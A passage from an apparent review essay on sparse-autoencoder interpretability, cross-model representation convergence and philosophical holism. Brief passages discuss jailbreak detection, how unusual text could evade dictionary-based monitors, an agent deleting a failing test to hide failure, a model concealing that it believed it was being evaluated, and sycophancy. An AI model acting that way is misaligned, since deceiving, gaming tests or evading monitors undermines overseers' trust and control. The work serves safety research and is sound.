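In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) test whether the relations among one model's latents resemble those among another's. They pair each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlates with it most. They then compare the pattern of relations among the paired latents' decoder directions across the two models.

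They use two measures for the second step. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether pairs of latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. This is close to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, but it compares distances between latents instead of between inputs. The other measure, SVCCA, finds combinations of dimensions in the two spaces that correlate, so it can give a high score even if one space is a stretched version of the other.

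For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. The RSA score was only 0.195, though the random score was almost zero. The two models' latents therefore seem to be arranged similarly if we allow for stretching, but the distances between latents agree only weakly across the models. Agreement also varied by subject. In two Pythia models, latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA and latents for countries scored 0.72. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, latents for countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than random pairing.

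These scores describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and similar tokens, pairs that shared no top token, and cases where several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. The comparison with random pairing shows that the remaining latents have related arrangements, but the rest of the dictionary may not.

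In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) instead train one dictionary for four language models from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a latent keeps the same index across models but has a different direction in each. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs. Its latents' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separately trained latents that the researchers paired after training.

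Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards latents for reconstructing the other models' vectors from one model's activity. The small loss in reconstruction is better evidence, because forcing very different models to share a list of latents could have made reconstruction much worse. Ognev and colleagues also added a later model, Qwen3.5-2B, without changing the list, which explained about 97% as much of that model's variance as the model's own SAE did.

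Latents with similar activity in different models did not always have similar effects. Labels that were clear in one model mostly remained clear in the others, although only 17% of cases passed the initial test for clarity. But when Ognev and colleagues calculated Arad and colleagues' output scores for the same latents in different models, the average correlation was only 0.48. A latent can therefore deserve the same label in two models but have different effects in each, which is a problem for the view that a latent's meaning is its function.

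### The platonic representation hypothesis

Some researchers compare whole models without looking for features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. Part of their evidence is that as vision and language models grow, the distances between inputs in their representations become more alike.

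The main measure is neighbour overlap. Researchers give images to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each image-caption pair, they list the *k* nearest other examples in each model and calculate the share of examples that the two lists have in common. Like Laakso and Cottrell's measure, this compares relations between inputs rather than single units.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Wider models score higher on certain measures even when their representations are unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best pair tends to score higher by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the image-caption pairs and used the resulting scores as a baseline.

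After the correction, convergence largely disappeared on global measures, which compare the arrangement of all the inputs. Neighbour overlap remained, but the models did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on which things are close to which. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

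Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that global convergence is still an open question. They show that the correction can remove a trend when researchers take the best score from many pairs of layers. At a fixed middle layer or the last layer, corrected global similarity still changed with language-model size in the same direction as it did before correction. They also rank agreement on distances as stronger than agreement on neighbours, because two models that agree on every distance must agree on neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can still have very different distances.

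Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of examples. Sophia Koepke and others found that it collapses in larger collections if *k* stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a labrador might be other dogs. In a very large one, they might all be labradors in similar poses, and the ten nearest could easily differ between two models that represent dogs in general similarly.

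*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) examines whether models can share structure without sharing the distances between inputs. One of its measures links all the inputs in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. But in the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues studied, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local evidence.

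Even strong convergence might not show that models represent the same reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of convergence can't solve the disjunction problem, the difficulty of explaining why "cat" doesn't mean "cat or fox". If two models both confuse foxes with cats in poor light, their agreement doesn't settle what either represents. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar structures but rejects the platonic explanation, in which Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events. The paper argues that a distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

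### Shared relations and shared atoms

The measures used to support the platonic hypothesis can't identify atoms, because rotating a model's activation space leaves them unchanged. Suppose a model represents an object that is neither blue nor square as (0, 0), one that is only blue as (1, 0), one that is only square as (0, 1), and one that is both as (1, 1). The distances between these vectors would be the same if the model's real units ran along the diagonals. The hypothesis that models share a representation, up to some transformation, gives no reason to prefer the axes to the diagonals without the further assumption that this representation is sparse. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the hypothesis and the assumption.

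Both atomists and holists can explain why two models share relations, such as placing "salt" near "pepper". Atomists can say that the models have learned the same atoms, which occur in similar texts, while holists can say that the shared relations are what make the models' meanings similar. Agreement between models also helps holists answer the objection that no two minds could share a meaning, because it suggests that separately trained networks can develop similar enough relations.

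Agreement between individual latents seems more favourable to atomism, but a holist can explain it too. If two networks have nearly the same overall structure, corresponding points should respond to similar inputs. Latents that match while their relations differ would be harder for a holist to explain. The weak agreement on distances in Lan and colleagues' study may be an example. However, the distance between decoder directions is a poor measure of how closely latents' meanings are related, as the latents for colours, days and temperatures showed.

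Similar training data could produce either kind of agreement. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and image captions are people's descriptions of the images that the vision models receive. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, so agreement depends on the network's training and not only on the text it is shown. But the network also learns the statistics of its text during that training. Peng and colleagues found that some latents persisted when they changed the SAE's training data, but they used the same embedding model throughout.

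A better test would change the language models' training data. Researchers could train one group of models on ordinary text and another on the same text without any passages about Australia, then compare their latents for squirrels. An atomist would expect these latents to match as well between the groups as within them. A strict holist would expect a difference, because "squirrel" is indirectly connected to "Australia". A molecularist would expect a difference only if removing the passages had changed something that belongs to the meaning of "squirrel". The comparison within each group is needed as a baseline, because latents can differ a great deal between seeds even when nothing else has changed.

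## Which interpretability claims survive holism

Without a test like that, holism remains possible. If a strong form of it were true, a unit's meaning would depend on the rest of the network and on whatever else is active at the time, and none of the four assumptions about fixed meanings would be safe to rely on in general. But many claims about latents concern only a certain kind of text, or even a single prompt, and these require much less than a context-free meaning.

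### Detecting a known property

A latent can serve as a detector if, on the kind of text where it will be used, it is active when the text has some property and inactive when it doesn't, often enough to be useful. The latent could mean something else entirely on other texts, so holism is little threat to detection. The more pressing question is whether SAEs make good detectors.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each question, they picked the latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared these SAE probes with five ordinary methods that use the model's activations directly. To keep the comparison fair, they chose whichever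 method did best on validation data and then applied it to new data, with and without SAE probes among the options. Including SAE probes made the results slightly worse on average.

SAEs also brought no meaningful improvement when there were few training examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some of the training answers were wrong. The team had expected them to help in these conditions, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

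One of the failures involved a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 at recognising English sentences containing the phrase "living room", where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent was inactive on the French phrase. The label is therefore false as a general claim, but it is true and still useful if restricted to English.

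Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tried to detect a harder property, whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. Their training prompts included several jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests, and their final test used different ones. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters. A linear probe on the full activation vector was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

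Smith and colleagues leave two explanations open. The network may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts. Or the network may have the concept and the SAE may have failed to learn it. They also found that a linear probe did worse on the new prompts when they trained it on the SAE's reconstructions, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. They doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists, and their team made SAE research a lower priority.

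The linear probe gives atomists modest evidence for a fixed direction, since the same weighted sum worked on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Lampinen and colleagues' probe for factual answers also worked in varied situations, but it stopped working when a long conversation put the model into a different role. Anyone making a detection claim should therefore name the contexts in which it has been tested.

Results for single neurons are broadly similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

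### Tests that random dictionaries can pass

A latent can be a good detector without being one of the network's own units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show this by training SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of their weights at or near random values. In one version, the encoder weights were fixed at random values, so training could set only each latent's threshold and decoder direction. In another, the decoder directions were fixed instead. In the mildest version, the decoder directions could move from their random starting points, but their cosine similarity to those points had to stay at 0.8 or more.

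The mildest version came close to fully trained SAEs on every test. In one comparison it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs. In another, its automatic labels predicted activity with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90. On RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without changing others, it did as well as a fully trained SAE or slightly better.

But a similarity of 0.8 allows more learning than it seems to. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent can move to

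$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which also has length 1 and has a similarity of 0.6 to $u$. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Each latent could therefore come to resemble a real feature quite strongly without breaking the rule.

The versions with fully fixed weights are stricter controls. They did clearly worse on some measures, explaining about 60% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on RAVEL, where a trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. They came much closer to the trained SAE at detection. When Korznikov and colleagues chose the best single latent for each property, the SAE with a random encoder averaged 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the trained one and 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track a given topic by chance.

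Korznikov and colleagues also tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how SAEs are tested, not as a verdict against them. A latent that predicts a property on new data is a working detector even if its weights are random, but its predictive success is poor evidence that the dictionary lists the network's features.

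### Finding patterns that nobody had specified

In all the detection experiments, the researchers chose the property in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the disappointing results. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who proposed the theory of atomic features, co-wrote the paper. If researchers already know which concept they want, they can collect examples and train a probe, or describe the concept in a prompt. An SAE is more useful for suggesting concepts they haven't thought of.

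Their main example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, find the latents that best predict clicks, and label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. They can then mark every headline as about a protest or not and test the hypothesis. In comparisons described by Peng, Movva and colleagues, this method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or using older topic models did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Similar work on people's choices between chatbot answers found that toxic answers often won and that answers emphasising environmental sustainability often lost.

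Holism barely affects this kind of discovery. The latent only has to suggest a hypothesis, which is then checked against the headlines themselves. Even if the latent misses half of the headlines about protests, or means something different in another set of texts, the check will still give the right answer. Researchers do need to test the hypothesis on headlines they didn't use to choose it, because some of the thousands of latents will predict clicks by chance.

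SAEs may have less of an advantage here than the headline example suggests. In a data set for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the best latents responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style. This was a real discovery about the data, but an ordinary classifier would have led to the same discovery, since it too was most active on punctuation when they ran it on other text.

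Confirming a hypothesis about headlines doesn't show that the language model itself uses the concept involved. Researchers need to intervene on the model to show that.

### Explaining a single answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, presents a method that combines discovery with intervention, one prompt at a time. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of a network's neuron layers instead of reconstructing its activations at one point. Each latent reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. When the largest transcoder replaced all the neurons of an 18-layer model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

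To explain a particular answer, they therefore build a corrected copy of the model for that prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at the values they had on that prompt. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original. It is also much simpler, because a latent $s$ contributes to the input of a later latent $t$ by

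$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. An attribution graph shows the latents as points and these contributions as arrows between them, with the unimportant ones removed.

This method holds the context fixed, so it doesn't need to assume that context makes no difference. The connection strengths apply to one prompt, and the labels only have to be true for that prompt. In one example, an 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them because all that matters for this answer is that the word starts with D. They base this description on the latents' role among the others in the graph, which is how a holist would expect to find out what the latents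 mean.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The model names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph suggests that it first identifies the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the graph's account of that prompt, because the graph predicted a specific new answer. Some swaps for places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, so the replacement may not fit equally well in every case.

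A graph doesn't always predict exactly what the model will do when one path fails. For 36 + 59, the graph contains one path that determines the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which supports the claim that the paths are separate.

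Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. One reason it fails on others is that it holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended and answered B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't explain why the model attended to that letter instead of A or C. In such cases, holding attention fixed protects the method from context but also leaves out the computation through which context determined the answer.

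Fixing the context also limits what we can conclude about other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve, although they often label latents as promoting a particular word. They also tried to study the connections that stay the same on every prompt. Many of the strongest link latents that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. The researchers had to use data on which latents are active together to find the connections that matter.

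Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in some contexts but may not operate in others. For example, in about half of the poems they examined, they found that the model had latents for a planned rhyme, such as "rabbit", before it began the line that would end with the word. A more general claim has to be tested on new poems, where it could fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study in which Hanna and Ameisen set two tests for a planning latent. The latent has to predict the word before the model writes it, and changing the latent has to affect whether the model writes the word.

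### Inventories and absences

People who worry about deceptive AI would like to check a model's active latents, find none for deception, and conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone. That conclusion requires much more of the dictionary than a detector or an attribution graph does. The dictionary must contain a latent for every form of deception, and each latent must be active whenever that form occurs.

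Dictionaries fall well short of this even for simple subjects. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that only just over half of the boroughs of London seem to have their own latents in Templeton and colleagues' work. Absorption leaves gaps in the latents that do exist. The transcoders also have errors that no latent accounts for. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a scrambled request for software that steals passwords, the model refused, but almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Someone trying to hide harmful behaviour could easily produce the kind of unusual text on which a dictionary is least reliable.

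An inactive latent can also be part of how the model reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include the "can't answer" latents that stayed inactive, which a graph of active latents leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

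Atomists can regard these as faults in current dictionaries and hope that better ones will remove them, but holists have less reason to hope so. If deception consists in how a model's representations of the facts, the listener and its own answer fit together, the model may have no separate feature for it, and a larger dictionary won't find one. Discussing the sycophancy latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, Chalmers makes the related point that a model, like a person, can flatter people without having the concept of flattery active.

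It is safer to treat the inference from absence as a claim about how well a detector works. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive and that a detector never raises a false alarm. If it catches half of the deceptive answers, an answer that doesn't trigger it still has about a 0.5% chance of being deceptive. If it catches 95% of them, the chance is about 0.05%. The inference therefore requires knowing how often the detector misses deception in the contexts where it will be used, which can't be estimated from the size of the dictionary.

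Complete inventories may still be possible for small, well-defined tasks. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could record each latent's activity on all of them. This record shows when a latent is active on these problems without relying on a label. They also found mistakes in their labels this way. Based on examples from ordinary text, they had taken one latent to mean that the sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The description is complete only for addition problems in that format, but a holist can accept it with that limit.

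### Beliefs and goals

Even a complete list of a model's active concepts wouldn't show what the model believes or wants. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. It could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew it was the first, we would still need to know whether the system had this as a goal or was only considering it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, which is roughly what a whole sentence expresses. Chalmers argues that AI safety needs a log of these attitudes, whereas SAEs mostly provide a log of concepts.

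Researchers may be able to recover some of the missing structure. Feng and others trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match each name with a country. Together, the probes can produce a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers suggests that researchers might combine SAEs with something similar. The resulting propositions would still come without attitudes such as belief or desire.

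Davidson's holism applies most directly to attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. We learn about people's attitudes largely from what they do, but an action is evidence for a belief only if we assume something about the person's desires. Suppose that an AI agent deletes a failing test. It may want to hide the failure and believe that nobody will check, or it may want to help and believe that the test is out of date. Either pair explains the deletion, so we have to work out the belief and the desire together, by finding a combination that also makes sense of the agent's other actions.

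Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. Chalmers prefers the philosopher David Lewis's version, in which the interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a person. For an AI system, these would include its weights and activations, which can help narrow the choice of interpretation. For example, a well-tested probe might indicate that the agent had represented the test as out of date before deleting it. That would favour the innocent explanation, but only in combination with what we know about how the agent uses such information.

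Attempts to edit a model's beliefs show why the connections matter. Chalmers describes how researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to go to Rome to see it, which suggests the model hadn't just memorised a phrase. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "Eiffel Tower". We would hesitate to say that a person who answered this way believed the tower was in Rome.

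Claims about beliefs and goals can therefore survive holism if they are about the whole system, but not if they infer one belief or goal from one active latent. A newer method from Anthropic avoids that inference by describing activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation vector into a description and another to rebuild the vector from that description. Unlike a list of labels, a sentence can express a proposition and an attitude toward it. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was under evaluation but didn't say so.

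The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the sentences to be true or even readable. The two language models could in principle develop a private code, or the first could add plausible details that aren't in the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. A description of one vector is also only part of the evidence that Davidson or Lewis would want before ascribing a belief.

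### Starting from the whole system

If beliefs and goals belong to the whole system, perhaps researchers should start by studying the whole system. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue for this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule. A large model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand will leave out a great deal, probably including the unusual cases in which models are most dangerous. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and uses those patterns to monitor or change the model.

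This is a good argument against trying to understand a model by reading a catalogue of its latents. The detection results also support it, since probes that start from a known property did better than SAEs. It is weaker against attribution graphs, because an explanation of why a model said "Austin" doesn't have to summarise the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent", which was too harsh even then, given the Texas experiment two months earlier.

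Starting from the top doesn't remove the problem of context either. Representation engineering often uses one direction for each property and assumes that it works the same way across prompts. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors can be unreliable, which shows that this assumption can fail. A direction for honesty can therefore be as sensitive to context as a latent for honesty. Researchers who start from properties they already know about are also less likely to discover new ones.

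In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. They object to the divide-and-conquer approach of much research on explaining AI, and recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. Their model is the life sciences, where researchers coordinate many methods to work out how a system is organised. A biologist who studies the heart, for example, has to both identify its parts and find out what it does for the body. On this view, holism still leaves reason to look for parts, as long as researchers study them in relation to the whole.

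Some defenders of decomposition think that SAEs look for the wrong parts. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neurons Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, which helped persuade researchers that superposition occurs. According to Cammarata, ordinary design improvements make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. For language models, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

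If this is right, it removes one of the four assumptions, since a network has the same neurons whichever dictionary someone trains on it. Each neuron also adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. But a neuron needn't have a fixed label. Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's uses into "modes", and one neuron that is mainly about Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. If other neurons determine which mode applies, the neuron is a stable part whose meaning depends on them, and a holist could accept that description.

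In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more attention to immediate safety work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change, including that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Investigations of particular incidents also depend less on context-free meanings than a full decomposition would, because they concern what a model did in a known situation.

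The table sets out what each kind of claim needs and how it would fare if representations were holistic.

| Claim | What it needs | Standing under holism |
|---|---|---|
| A latent or probe detects a property in a certain kind of text | A reliable link on similar texts | Survives, though ordinary probes usually do better than SAEs |
| A pattern that an SAE suggested is real | A check on new data that doesn't use the latent | Survives as a claim about the data |
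| Certain latents led to a particular answer | Labels and effects that are right for that prompt | Survives where interventions confirm it |
| The same latents do the same job on other prompts | Labels and effects that stay the same across those prompts | Open until someone tests it on them |
| No latent for a property is active, so the property is absent | A complete dictionary whose latents have no gaps | Fails in general, and is unsafe with current dictionaries even if atomism is true |
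| A model has a certain belief or goal | An interpretation that fits many of its states and actions together | Survives as a claim about the whole system, but one latent can't establish it |
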